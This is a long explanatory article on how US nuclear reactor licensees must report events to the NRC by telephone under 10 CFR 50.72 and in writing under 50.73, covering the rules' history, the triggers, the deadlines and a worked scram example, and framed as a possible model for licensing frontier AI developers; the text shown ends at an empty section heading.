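# How US Nuclear Plants Report Events, How Reports Lead to Enforcement, and What Frontier AI Licensing Could Borrow

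## What is a reactor licence, and why must the plant report events?

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power reactor in the United States. The NRC is the federal agency that licenses, inspects and penalises civilian nuclear plants. The company, which the rules call the licensee, must report certain events at the plant to the NRC. It reports some by telephone within hours, under section 50.72 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72), and a wider set in writing within 60 days, under 10 CFR 50.73. A report can lead to an inspection, a penalty or, rarely, an order against the licence. This system has been roughly the same since 1984, and is a possible model for licensing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

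The NRC dates from 1975. It replaced the Atomic Energy Commission because of concern that one agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power (Kaufman, 2025, *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack*). Five commissioners lead it, each serving a five-year term. Their independence from the White House is now in dispute. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a former chair, and critics called the dismissal illegal.

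### The licence and its limits

An operating licence permits a company to run a particular reactor at a particular site, up to a stated power, for a fixed term of up to 40 years. The NRC can renew the licence. Its most detailed conditions are in the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence.

These limits come from the plant's safety analysis. A licence applicant calculates what would happen in a list of accidents, such as a coolant pipe breaking while the power grid is down. The calculation assumes, for example, that the emergency diesel generators start within seconds and that a tank holds at least a certain volume of water. The technical specifications turn such assumptions into limits that operators can check. At a typical plant with two emergency diesels, both must be in working order whenever the reactor is running. If one breaks down, the licensee commonly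 has 72 hours to repair it before operators must shut the reactor down. A licensee that ran the reactor for five days with a broken diesel would have violated its licence even if the diesel was never needed.

### How a reactor stays safe

A reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and control rods slow fission by absorbing neutrons. In a scram, or reactor trip, the protection system or the operators insert the rods rapidly, and fission nearly stops within seconds. If the turbine that takes the reactor's steam suddenly stops while the reactor is at high power, the protection system typically triggers a scram automatically.

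The fuel still produces heat after the scram because radioactive fragments in it keep decaying. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts immediately afterwards. The heat output falls quickly, but pumps must keep carrying the heat away or the fuel will eventually melt.

The reporting rules protect four jobs, called safety functions:

- shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, for example with the control rods;
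- removing residual heat, for example with the cooling pumps;
- controlling the release of radioactive material, for example with valves that seal the containment building;
- mitigating an accident, for example with emergency systems that flood the core after a pipe breaks.

Plants have redundant sets of equipment for these functions, and engineers call each set a train. While the pump in train A is being repaired, the pump in train B can still cool the core. Losing one train therefore usually means the plant has a limited time to repair it, while losing both removes the safety function. Redundancy protects much less against a fault that affects both trains at once, such as the same wrong part in both diesel generators.

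Three physical barriers stand between the fuel and the public: the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the steel vessel and piping that hold the cooling water, and the containment building around them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested all three. A valve in the cooling system stuck open and let water escape. The fuel overheated and its tubes failed, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

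Core damage frequency expresses the combined risk of such failures as one number, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel suffers bad damage. Analysts list the ways an accident could start, then multiply the frequency of each start by the chance that the safeguards against it fail. Take some invented figures. A plant loses its grid supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Both diesels then fail one time in 1,000, and the operators fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The contribution of this sequence is

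0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000003 per year,

or three in a million. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum over all the sequences that the analysts have thought of. If the sum came to one in 100,000 a year, a hundred such reactors would suffer core damage about once in a thousand years on average. The result is only as good as the failure rates that go into it, and analysts take many of those rates from records of past events, including the reports that licensees file.

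### Resident inspectors

The NRC can learn what is happening at a plant without waiting for a report, because it keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They are NRC employees with an office on the site. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (March 2026) calls them the agency's "eyes and ears". Under 10 CFR 50.70, the licensee must give them the same immediate access as its regular employees, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Residents walk through equipment rooms, watch tests and read the control-room log. If a shift manager failed to report a scram, a resident would very probably hear of it within a day.

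A licensee that considers not reporting an event has to account for the chance that NRC inspectors may discover it. They are less likely to discover hidden defects, because two inspectors cannot recheck the design calculation behind every valve. For these defects, the NRC depends heavily on what the licensee finds and chooses to disclose.

Routine inspection is also shrinking. On March 25, 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner version of the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's programme for inspecting operating reactors and grading their performance. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, the vote cuts baseline inspection hours, the minimum for every plant, by 38 percent. The NRC's reasons are that the performance of operating plants has improved since 2000 and that some inspections produced few findings. The resident inspectors will stay, but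 regional teams will be smaller and visit less often, and inspectors will do some of the work remotely. The agency will probably rely more on the resident inspectors and on the licensees' own reports.

In an emergency, the NRC can also receive readings such as reactor pressure, water level and radiation directly from the plant, through a computer link to its operations centre. But the licensee has to activate the link, and is required to do so only after declaring an emergency of the second-lowest class or above.

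### Where the reporting rules came from

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The plant's managers did not declare an emergency until nearly 7 a.m. When they called the NRC's regional office, they reached an answering service, and the office's staff learned of the accident only at about 7:45, after much of the core had overheated.

The NRC first tried to fix the problem by request. It had a dedicated telephone line installed at every operating plant that rang in the NRC's operations centre as soon as someone picked up the handset. It also sent bulletins and letters asking licensees to call within one hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition. Bulletins were not binding, and they did not describe the events in enough detail. Licensees several times failed to report significant events at once, according to the NRC's *Information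 Notice No. 80-06* (1980).

The agency then turned the request into a rule, the original 10 CFR 50.72. It took effect on February 29, 1980, the day it was published, because the NRC judged the need urgent enough to skip the usual public comment. Licensees now had to telephone the NRC within one hour of any of twelve kinds of event. These included anything that set off the emergency plan, any breach of a safety limit, sabotage and every scram, as well as serious injuries on the site and strikes by operators or guards. For the most urgent kinds, the licensee had to keep the line open until the NRC agreed to close it.

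Congress strengthened the duty in the same year through the NRC's authorization act for fiscal year 1980. The act made it a condition of every power reactor licence to notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could release radioactive fission products above the normal limits. The NRC could treat a violation as grounds for revoking the licence. Some utilities later objected that the agency could enforce its regulations without a special licence condition, but the NRC adopted the condition because Congress had asked for it.

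Experience with the 1980 rule was mixed. The NRC described the rule's faults in its notice of the revised rule, which DeYoung (1983) sent to Congress. Licensees had been calling the NRC when a worker with chest pains went to hospital, when a security computer failed for a few minutes, or when the reading on a vent stack monitor rose by a few percent while radiation stayed 100,000 times below the limit. Callers often could not say whether they were reporting under 50.72, under their technical specifications or as a courtesy, so the duty officer could not judge how seriously the licensee took the event.

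Written reports had a different problem. Each plant's technical specifications defined "reportable occurrence", and the definitions varied, so a fault that required a report at one plant might not require one at another. Event counts were therefore hard to compare across the industry.

Two rules in 1983 dealt with both problems. On July 26 the NRC published 10 CFR 50.73, which set a single list of events for which the licensee of any operating power reactor must submit a written licensee event report (LER). In August it completed a revised 50.72, matching the wording and thresholds to the new list wherever possible. A February 1983 staff draft, included with Stello (1983), *CRGR Meeting Number 32 Agenda Modification*, described this coordination as perhaps the most important improvement. The draft also added events that the 1980 list had missed, such as a major loss of the plant's ability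 to assess an emergency or communicate during one.

The NRC received twenty letters on its proposal for the revised 50.72, fifteen of them from utilities that owned or operated nuclear plants. Some of the changes it made in response went beyond drafting:

- **Evacuations.** The proposal would have required a report of any uncontrolled release that led staff to evacuate a building. Ten commenters criticised the criterion as unclear and warned that it could make staff reluctant to evacuate. The NRC replaced it with a test of whether the event significantly hampered people in running the plant safely.
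- **Scrams.** Several utilities wanted scrams taken off the one-hour list, and some called them "non-events". The NRC gave licensees four hours but kept the duty, because information about scrams had helped it identify safety problems.
- **Small releases.** The NRC raised the threshold for radioactive releases from a quarter of the allowable limit to twice the limit, averaged over an hour.

The evacuation dispute matters most for anyone designing a similar rule, because people on the spot have a reason to avoid a protective action if taking it triggers a report. The NRC accepted a related argument about time. The February draft would have given licensees only 15 minutes to report the three higher classes of emergency, but the final rule kept the one-hour limit. DeYoung explained that the agency did not want to distract operators in the first critical minutes of an accident.

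Both rules took effect at the start of 1984. The NRC relaxed them in 2000, and they remain in force but may soon change again. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor regulations to carry out Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025 instruction to modernise them. The proposal would update the rules for reporting non-emergency events (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The NRC plans to publish the final version on March 31, 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

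### What the reports are for

The NRC collects reports to help it respond to emergencies and to apply operating experience to the running of plants, according to its manual for trainees, the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*.

The telephone report mainly helps the NRC respond to an emergency. A duty officer at NRC headquarters takes the call, asks about the condition of the plant and how it might worsen, and briefs managers or starts a response. The agency must judge for itself whether the reactor is safe and will likely stay safe. It also wants the facts early when the plant is in no danger but the public is worried, a need it had already stressed in 1980.

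LERs help the NRC and plant owners learn from events. In an LER, the licensee gives the root cause of the event and the corrective action. Specialists at headquarters compare the reports to find trends and precursors, which are lesser events that could have grown into accidents. A valve that sticks at one plant may be installed at twenty others, and the NRC can warn their owners before it sticks there. One report could hardly serve both learning and emergency response, because a caller in the first hour seldom knows the cause, and an account written weeks later is too late to help an emergency team.

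### From report to sanction

After a licensee reports an event, NRC staff screen the report for safety significance. If the report concerns them, inspectors look into the event. They may record a finding, meaning the licensee fell short of a standard it should have met, or a violation, meaning it broke a legal requirement. The NRC can then respond with closer inspection, a fine or an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the licence.

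Most reports end at screening. According to the NRC manual, the vast majority do not require the agency to activate its incident response programme. PRIA's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026), a summary of an official notice, gives the agency's estimate of 563 responses a year on the worksheets for telephone notifications, at half an hour each. That total includes responses from fuel facilities, research reactors and users of nuclear materials as well as power reactors.

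## Which events must be phoned in, and how fast?

Under 10 CFR 50.72, a licensee must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The NRC calls this report an event notification. The agency last amended the rule in March 2023, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the rule (current to July 9, 2026).

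The rule still appears to be in force unchanged, and the September proposal to update the non-emergency triggers is not yet law. The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026), last updated on August 27, lists no amendment to Part 50 taking effect after June 5. In October the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under Executive Order 14300, but that rule concerns the reuse of data from government demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

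The table below lists every event that triggers a phone report. The last column shows whether the same event also needs a written LER, as set out in the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2013).

| Deadline for the call | Trigger | Written report too? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after telling state and local agencies, and within 1 hour of the declaration | The licensee declares an emergency | Not for the declaration itself |
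| 1 hour | Operators depart from the technical specifications in an emergency, as 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows | Yes |
| 4 hours | Operators begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require | Only if they complete it |
| 4 hours | Emergency core cooling water enters the reactor's cooling system in response to a valid signal, or should have done | Yes |
| 4 hours | The reactor protection system operates while the reactor is critical | Yes |
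| 4 hours | The licensee plans a news release, or notifies another government agency, about an event related to health, safety or the environment | No |
| 8 hours | The plant, including its main safety barriers, is seriously degraded | Yes |
| 8 hours | The plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | Yes |
| 8 hours | One of the listed safety systems starts in response to a valid signal | Yes |
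| 8 hours | An event or condition could, at the time of discovery, have prevented a safety function | Yes |
| 8 hours | A radioactively contaminated person needs transport to an offsite medical facility for treatment | No |
| 8 hours | The plant suffers a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, respond offsite or communicate offsite | No |

For non-emergency events, the licensee must call "as soon as practical" and no later than the deadline, which allows operators time to deal with the plant first. The clock normally starts when the event occurs. If the event is over by the time someone discovers it, the clock starts at discovery, according to the NRC manual for trainees. One call can cover several triggers if the licensee makes it by the earliest deadline.

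The caller must also name the emergency class or say whether the report is due within one, four or eight hours. This requirement addresses a problem with the 1980 rule, under which duty officers often could not tell why a licensee was calling.

### Declared emergencies

Each licensee has an emergency plan that sorts emergencies into four classes. A loss of electrical power shows how one fault can climb through all four at a typical plant:

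- In an unusual event, safety may be declining, but nobody expects a release that would need a response outside the site. For example, the plant has had no grid power for 15 minutes and its diesel generators are supplying the safety equipment.
- In an alert, safety has declined substantially or may do so. The plant is down to one source of power for that equipment.
- In a site area emergency, functions that protect the public have failed or probably will. The grid and all the diesels have been out for 15 minutes.
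- In a general emergency, severe core damage has begun or is imminent, and the containment building may fail to hold the radioactive material. The power loss has lasted so long that the core will soon overheat.

After declaring any of these, the licensee first tells state and local agencies, whose officials decide whether people nearby should shelter or leave. The licensee must then call the NRC immediately.

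The one-hour limit runs from the declaration, so a licensee that is slow to recognise an emergency has longer to call. At Three Mile Island, the NRC's regional staff heard of the accident within an hour of the declaration and within four hours of the scram. The call would have been on time if judged only against today's outer limits. Appendix E to Part 50 now separately limits slow declarations by requiring licensees to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the control room receiving readings that warrant one.

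Sometimes a licensee realises afterwards that conditions had met the criteria for an emergency that nobody declared. Some licensees have then declared the emergency and immediately ended it. According to the manual, NRC staff consider that unnecessary and accept a call within one hour of the discovery.

### One hour: departing from the licence

The only non-emergency trigger with a one-hour deadline is a departure from a licence condition or technical specification under 10 CFR 50.54(x). The rule allows this in an emergency if operators must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within those requirements. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first.

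Suppose the only cooling water reaching the core flows through a valve that an automatic signal is about to close. Although the technical specifications require the signal to stay in service, the operators block it. They have acted lawfully, but the plant is now outside the limits that its safety analysis supports. The NRC needs to know quickly so it can judge the danger and check the operators' reasoning while they can still change their decision.

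A licensee that has already reported the situation as a declared emergency does not need to call again about the departure. Likewise, an event reported under a more urgent heading does not need to be reported again under one with a later deadline.

### Four hours: shutdowns, scrams and publicity

The technical specifications often require operators to shut the reactor down if they cannot repair safety equipment in time. Operators must call the NRC within four hours of starting such a shutdown. If a diesel generator is still broken after the 72 hours allowed for repair, for example, the four hours start when operators begin lowering the reactor's power. They must make the call even if they repair the diesel halfway through and return to full power. In that case they do not have to file a written report of the shutdown, because 50.73 covers only completed ones.

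Emergency core cooling systems force water into the reactor when it loses coolant. A licensee must phone in any event that "results or should have resulted" in these systems injecting water in response to a valid signal. The words "should have" extend the requirement to worse outcomes, such as when the pumps fail to start when the reactor needs them and no water goes in.

The scram trigger applies whenever the reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction is sustaining itself. Scrams that are part of a planned sequence are exempt. For example, operators need not report a scram when they end an ordinary shutdown by lowering power and then tripping the reactor, as their procedure directs.

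The news-release trigger is mainly for events that worry the public. The rule's two examples are a death on the site and an accidental release of contaminated materials. The trigger can also cover events with little bearing on reactor safety. If a truck spills fuel in the plant's car park and the licensee reports it to the state environmental agency, the licensee would normally have to call the NRC too.

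Because this trigger depends partly on whether the licensee plans a news release, a licensee could avoid the call by cancelling the release, unless it also had to notify another agency. The incentive to do this is probably weak for serious events, because most of them would meet another trigger anyway.

### Eight hours: damage, safety systems and lost capabilities

A main cooling pipe with a crack through its wall is an example of a seriously degraded barrier. An unanalysed condition can exist without any damage. For example, engineers might discover that one burst pipe would flood the room that holds both trains' pumps, which the safety analysis had overlooked. The pumps all work, but the plant is less safe than the regulator assumed when licensing it.

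The list of safety systems whose start requires a call includes:

- the reactor protection system, which matters here mainly when the reactor is not critical, because the four-hour trigger covers the rest;
- the valves that seal the containment building, if the signal affects more than one system, or several main steam valves;
- emergency core cooling systems and the backup systems that supply water to the reactor or its steam generators;
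- the sprays and fans that cool the containment building;
- emergency power supplies, usually diesel generators. The Oconee plant in South Carolina uses hydroelectric units instead, and the rule names them specifically.

The medical reporting requirement covers much less than what licensees reported under the 1980 rule. Licensees no longer have to call under this requirement when a worker has chest pains, but they must call if a worker who needs hospital treatment has radioactive material on his clothes.

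The last eight-hour trigger is the loss of equipment that people would need in an emergency, such as a large share of the control-room instruments, the dedicated telephone line to the NRC or the system for warning people offsite. Losing the sirens around a plant could make a reactor failure more harmful, though not more likely.

### Why most triggers do not require harm

The triggers about the reactor itself describe the condition of the plant or the operation of its safety systems, and none requires an injury or a release of radioactive material. Plants have redundant safeguards, which is a good reason to write the triggers this way. A plant can lose several safeguards and still produce electricity normally, so a rule based on harm might produce its first report only after the last safeguard had failed.

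The safety-function trigger covers any event or condition that "could have prevented" the plant from performing one of the four safety functions, whether or not the plant needed that function at the time. For example, if engineers find the same defective part in both emergency diesel generators, the licensee must call even if the plant has never lost grid power. The cause may be a broken component or a mistake in a procedure, design or calculation.

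The trigger would be very broad without its exemption for individual component failures. A licensee need not report one under this heading if redundant equipment in the same system was operable and available to perform the required function. For a system with pumps A and B, either of which is sufficient, the exemption works as follows:

- Pump A breaks while pump B is available. The licensee need not call.
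- Pump A breaks while pump B is in pieces for maintenance. The licensee must call, because neither pump could do the job.
- Pump A breaks because of a design error that would also stop pump B. The licensee must call, although pump B has not yet failed.

The exemption applies only if the backup equipment is "in the same system." Many boiling-water reactors have a high-pressure coolant injection system with only one main pump. If that pump fails, the licensee cannot use the exemption just because a different system could also cool the core.

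The telephone rule uses the present tense and the written rule uses the past, so a call is due if a condition "significantly degrades" safety and an LER is due if it "significantly degraded" safety. The safety-function trigger explicitly covers only what could have prevented the function "at the time of discovery". If engineers find that both pumps were out of service for an afternoon last month but work now, this trigger does not require a call. The difference fits the purposes of the two reports, because an emergency team cannot respond to a danger that has already passed.

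### Valid and invalid signals

Safety systems sometimes start when they aren't needed. A start, or actuation, is valid if the system responded to real plant conditions or if operators started it deliberately outside a planned test. For example, an emergency diesel's start is valid if voltage has dropped, but invalid if a broken relay caused it while voltage was normal.

Licensees need not phone in invalid actuations, except when a critical reactor scrams. They must report any such scram, even one caused by a faulty instrument that wrongly registered high power. One likely reason is that a false scram at full power still disturbs the whole plant and makes it depend on its cooling systems, whereas a diesel running unnecessarily does not.

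A problem that occurs during an invalid start can still be reportable. If the diesel starts on a false signal and then breaks down, the licensee must consider whether the breakdown meets the safety-function trigger or another one.

### Old events and doubtful cases

Licensees must phone in a non-emergency event only if it occurred within three years of the date of discovery. Suppose an engineer checking records in October 2026 realises that a diesel start in 2025, which staff had blamed on a faulty relay, was a response to a real loss of voltage. The licensee has eight hours from that discovery to call. If the start had happened in 2022, the licensee would not have to call.

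At most plants the shift manager decides whether to report, using a written procedure that lists the criteria. The staff on shift generally call if they are unsure. If engineers later conclude that the event was not reportable, the licensee calls again to retract the notification and explain why. The NRC sets no deadline for retractions.

This arrangement lets the shift manager act before the analysis is complete and makes a mistaken call easy to correct. As a result, the raw number of notifications overstates the number of reportable events unless someone removes the retracted ones.

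### What the licensee must report after the first call

While the event continues, the licensee must immediately report if conditions worsen or if the emergency class changes or ends. It must also report the results of its assessments and how well its protective measures are working. If the NRC asks, the licensee must keep a line open continuously.

The licensee must also report information about plant behaviour "that is not understood". Without this duty, a licensee could reasonably wait until it had an explanation. Specialists outside the control room may recognise a pattern that the operators have missed. At Three Mile Island, the operators took more than two hours to realise that a valve had stuck open, and their puzzling readings would have been useful to anyone trying to help.

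The duty works only if the operators know that they do not understand what is happening, so a crew that is confidently wrong would not report anything under it. This is one reason for the duty officer to ask for the readings as well as the crew's interpretation, and for the NRC to receive some readings directly during an emergency.

The NRC kept this duty for plants licensed under Part 53, a framework it published in March 2026 to suit a wider range of reactor designs. The separate rule for these plants, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* (eCFR), limits the duty to "important information" but has the same one-hour, four-hour and eight-hour deadlines.

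Its list of triggers is shorter because it omits those for emergency core cooling and the start of listed safety systems, probably because some new designs will not have those systems. But it adds a four-hour report for an unplanned movement, change of state or chemical interaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material. In a reactor with molten fuel, that could mean fuel leaking into a room or solidifying in a pipe.

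The Part 53 rule also drops the news-release, medical and safety-function triggers. Design differences do not readily explain dropping the safety-function trigger, since every reactor must remove heat and control radioactive material. Some losses of a safety function would still be reportable as a seriously degraded or unanalysed condition, but the licensee would have to judge how serious they were.

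### Example: a reactor trip at 02:00

A hypothetical event at a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, shows how the deadlines apply. Hot water from such a reactor passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. The main feedwater pumps replace the water that boils away. If the pumps stop, the steam generators start to dry out and the reactor loses its normal means of removing heat.

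At 02:00 on a Monday, the reactor loses main feedwater while at full power, and the protection system trips it. The water level in the steam generators falls, and auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply, starts automatically. It has two pumps, one in each train, and either can supply enough water to remove the residual heat. Pump A fails shortly after starting. Pump B keeps running, and the plant stays stable without needing emergency core cooling.

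On Wednesday engineers learn why pump A failed. Maintenance workers had fitted the wrong part 40 days before the trip, and the pump could not have performed its function at any time since. The technical specifications allow the plant to run for only 72 hours with one auxiliary feedwater pump out of service. Records show that pump B was available throughout the 40 days, and an inspection finds the correct part in it.

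The licensee's telephone duties are as follows:

| What happened | Trigger | Call due by |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor trips from full power, Monday 02:00 | Protection system operates while the reactor is critical: 4 hours | Monday 06:00 |
| Auxiliary feedwater starts, moments after 02:00 | Valid start of a listed safety system: 8 hours | Monday, about 10:00 |
| Pump A fails, Monday | None, because pump B is available | No call |
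| Engineers discover the wrong part, Wednesday | None | No call |

The shift manager can meet both Monday deadlines with one call before 06:00 that names the four-hour and eight-hour triggers. The auxiliary feedwater start is valid because the water level really was low. The scram would be reportable even if a faulty instrument had caused it. These facts would not normally require the licensee to declare an emergency, because the reactor is shut down and its heat removal is working.

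Pump A's failure affects residual heat removal, one of the four safety functions, but the exemption applies because this is an individual component failure and pump B was operable and available in the same system. The NRC will very likely hear about the failure anyway, because the duty officer will ask for a full description of the event and the plant's condition. While the event lasts, a pump that has stopped for no known reason is also arguably plant behaviour "that is not understood".

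Wednesday's discovery is well within the three-year limit, but it meets none of the criteria for a phone report. Running the plant for more than 72 hours without pump A violated the technical specifications, and that kind of violation requires only a written report. The safety function was not at risk at the time of discovery, because pump B still worked.

If engineers instead found the same wrong part in pump B at 14:00 on Wednesday, while the plant still needed auxiliary feedwater to remove heat, the licensee would have to call by 22:00. The exemption would no longer apply because both pumps would have the same defect.

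With pump B in working order, the only phone call the licensee must make is about a successful scram and a backup system that supplied enough water. The plant's 40 days with only one working auxiliary feedwater pump are arguably more worrying, but the licensee has 60 days from discovery to report them in writing.

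## Which events need a written report, and what goes in it?

A licensee must send the NRC a licensee event report (LER) within 60 days of discovering any event listed in 10 CFR 50.73. The list covers most events that must be reported by phone and several that don't need a call. The rule, as given in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, was last amended in 2007. The NRC's September 2026 proposal also aims to reduce routine reporting and record-keeping, according to Hale.

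The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, usually called NUREG-1022, explains how to apply both rules. It is not legally binding, but it describes which practices NRC staff will accept from licensees.

### How the written rule differs from the telephone rule

When the technical specifications require a shutdown, the licensee phones the NRC once the shutdown starts but writes an LER only if operators complete it. At a pressurised-water reactor, a shutdown is normally complete when the reactor reaches hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still hot.

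For a lost safety function, the licensee must phone the NRC only if the problem still exists when someone discovers it, but must write an LER if the problem occurred at any time in the previous three years.

Despite this limit on phone calls, the guidance requires a licensee to both call and submit a written report about a seriously degraded or unanalysed condition from the past three years, even if the condition has ended.

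The written rule covers invalid actuations, the false starts that the telephone rule mostly excludes. A licensee need not report one if the system was properly out of service or had already performed its function. It may report any other invalid actuation by phoning the NRC within 60 days instead of writing an LER, unless the false signal tripped a critical reactor. The written rule also adds emergency service water systems to the list of safety systems, if they normally stand idle and carry heat away to a river, lake or other body of water.

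### Conditions that the licence prohibits

A licensee must file an LER if the plant operated in a way that its technical specifications prohibited, a trigger that the telephone rule lacks. Typically, equipment was out of service for longer than the time allowed to repair it plus the time allowed to shut down. With 72 hours for repair and six hours to reach hot standby, the limit is 78 hours. A licensee that exceeded the limit must report even if nobody knew about the fault at the time and staff fixed it as soon as they found it.

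A failed test often does not show when the equipment broke. A standby pump, for example, may sit idle between monthly tests. In its guidance, the NRC tells licensees to assume that the fault began at the time of the test unless they have firm evidence that it began earlier. If the test was late, they should assume that the fault began when the test was due.

The first assumption keeps routine test failures out of the system, but it favors licensees. A fault that appears at a random time between monthly tests goes undetected for about two weeks on average, so some unreported failures have probably lasted longer than a 72-hour limit.

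Firm evidence often comes from maintenance records. In one of the guidance's examples, a standby component with a seven-day limit fails its 30-day test. Staff then learn that workers assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier and that the post-maintenance test did not reveal the mistake. The licensee must write an LER because the fault lasted longer than seven days. Several similar faults in one round of tests can also be evidence. If many safety valves open at the wrong pressure, they probably drifted over time, and the licensee must investigate whether they did.

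The rule has three exceptions:

- The requirement was administrative, such as one about the plant's organisational structure.
- Staff performed a test late, but the equipment passed.
- The NRC had changed the technical specifications before the discovery, so that the condition was no longer prohibited.

### Threats to the plant and radioactive releases

A licensee must write an LER if a natural event or other outside hazard actually threatened the plant's safety or significantly hampered staff in running it safely. The NRC sets no numerical limits. A major forest fire that clearly endangers the plant is reportable, but a small brush fire that firefighters quickly control on a remote part of the site is not. Laying sandbags as a precaution does not require a report. The telephone rule once had a matching trigger, but the NRC deleted it and now relies on the licensee to declare an emergency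 if the threat is serious enough.

A separate clause applies the same test to hazards inside the plant, including fires, toxic gas and radioactive releases. In 1983 the NRC chose wording about hampering staff instead of a duty to report evacuations, and the clause still uses that wording.

The rule also requires a licensee to report any airborne radioactive release that raised concentrations in a public area above 20 times the NRC's limits, averaged over one hour. The same multiple applies to liquid releases at the point where they enter a river or other body of water, except for tritium and dissolved noble gases.

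This threshold is far below the level at which anyone would fall ill. The NRC derives its air limits from a dose of 50 millirem to a person who breathes air at the limit for a whole year. One hour at 20 times the limit would give that person

20 × 50 ÷ 8,760 = about 0.11 millirem,

or roughly what an American receives from natural background radiation in three hours. A release therefore becomes reportable because it suggests that the plant has lost control of some radioactive material, long before it could injure someone.

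### One cause that affects several trains

Two clauses deal with common-cause failures, in which a single fault affects several trains. These failures undermine redundancy. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both, they fail together about one time in 1,000.

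The safety-function trigger would miss some of these cases because it exempts individual component failures. If workers put the wrong grease on a valve in train A of three systems, train B would still work in each system, so all three safety functions would remain available. The plant would not have to report the grease under that trigger, even though workers might put it on the train B valves next.

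One common-cause clause therefore requires an LER if a single cause disabled at least one independent train in each of several systems, or two independent trains in one system. For example, if the same defect disabled two of a system's three pumps, the licensee would have to report it even if the third pump could still cool the core.

The other clause covers a single cause that "could have prevented" trains in two or more different systems from performing a safety function. It has exceptions for normal wear and for dependencies expected from the approved design. For example, one diesel generator may supply train A of many systems. If it breaks, those trains all lose their backup power, but the NRC knew that when it licensed the plant.

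### When the 60 days start

The 60 days start when someone discovers the event, not when the licensee finishes evaluating it. If a technician sees a problem on Monday and a supervisor reviews it on Friday, the NRC counts from Monday, so delaying the review does not give the licensee more time to report.

Some conditions are harder to date because the first observation doesn't show whether anything is wrong. For example, a calculation that looks odd may turn out to be correct. The guidance allows the licensee to evaluate such a condition first, at a speed that matches its importance to safety. The licensee must act, including by reporting, once it begins to have significant doubts that the equipment works or no longer has a reasonable expectation that it does.

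The discovery date can be much later than the date the condition began. Suppose staff take a sample from a control-room air filter on day 1, and the laboratory's failing result arrives on day 20. The plant was allowed seven days to repair the filter train and six hours to reach hot standby, so it had exceeded the limit before anyone could have known about the failure.

Discussing an event with a resident inspector does not replace an LER. Some plant staff have wrongly assumed that it does, or that they don't need to report a problem the NRC found itself. Without a written report, specialists elsewhere would have no record of the event to compare with others.

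### Borderline cases

Licensees can use engineering judgement to decide whether an event is reportable. For a simple case, the NRC accepts the judgement of one technically qualified person, but a complex case may warrant a documented analysis. The guidance recommends recording who made the decision, when and why, but the rule does not require it. An inspector may therefore have little to check when a licensee decides not to report an event.

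Since 1983, the Commission's policy has been that licensees using engineering judgement to assess a possible unanalysed condition should report it if they are unsure whether they need to. The guidance gives two examples involving missing fire protection. A licensee must report a missing barrier if it leaves both trains needed for a safe shutdown without the required separation from fire. It need not report protective wrap missing from one train if another train in a separate fire area still has the required protection.

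A licensee must also report some information that fits none of the triggers. Under 10 CFR 50.9, it has two working days to notify the NRC of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. Although this duty depends on the licensee's own judgment of significance, the NRC says a licensee "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The NRC can treat the licensee's actions, such as sending a team of engineers to study a problem, as evidence that it considered the problem significant.

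The guidance also encourages voluntary LERs on less significant matters that might interest other plants. If a licensee decides an LER was unnecessary, it can cancel the report by sending a letter that explains why. The NRC deletes cancelled LERs from its database but keeps retracted phone notifications alongside the retraction.

### What an LER must contain

The licensee writes the LER on a standard NRC form. The account must be clear to a reader who understands nuclear plants but has never seen this one. The rule does not give a reason for each item, but the uses are mostly apparent:

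| Required content | Main use |
|---|---|
| A short abstract and a full narrative, with times, plant conditions and equipment already out of service | Lets outsiders reconstruct the event |
| The cause of each equipment failure or personnel error, and how each part failed, if known | Separates a random breakdown from a defect that may recur |
| The causes and circumstances of any human error behind the event | Shows whether a procedure, a label or training contributed |
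| How staff discovered each failure or procedural error | Shows whether testing works or chance revealed the fault |
| The maker and model of each failed component, with standard codes for its system and function | Lets analysts and other plants search for the same equipment |
| The safety consequences, including what other equipment could have done the same job | Shows how much protection was left |
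| Corrective actions, including those to prevent similar events | Gives inspectors commitments to check |
| Earlier similar events at the plant that the licensee knows of | Shows whether previous repairs failed |

The LER must also include an estimate of how long a disabled safety train stayed out of service after the failure was discovered, and the name of someone who can answer questions.

The words "if known" allow a licensee to file on time before it has found the cause. It can submit a revised LER later, and the NRC can demand more information in writing if an event is unusually complex or significant.

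The licensee writes the safety assessment itself and has an interest in describing the consequences as minor. The requirement to list the other available equipment reduces this problem, because NRC analysts can use the list to estimate the consequences themselves.

### Who reads the reports

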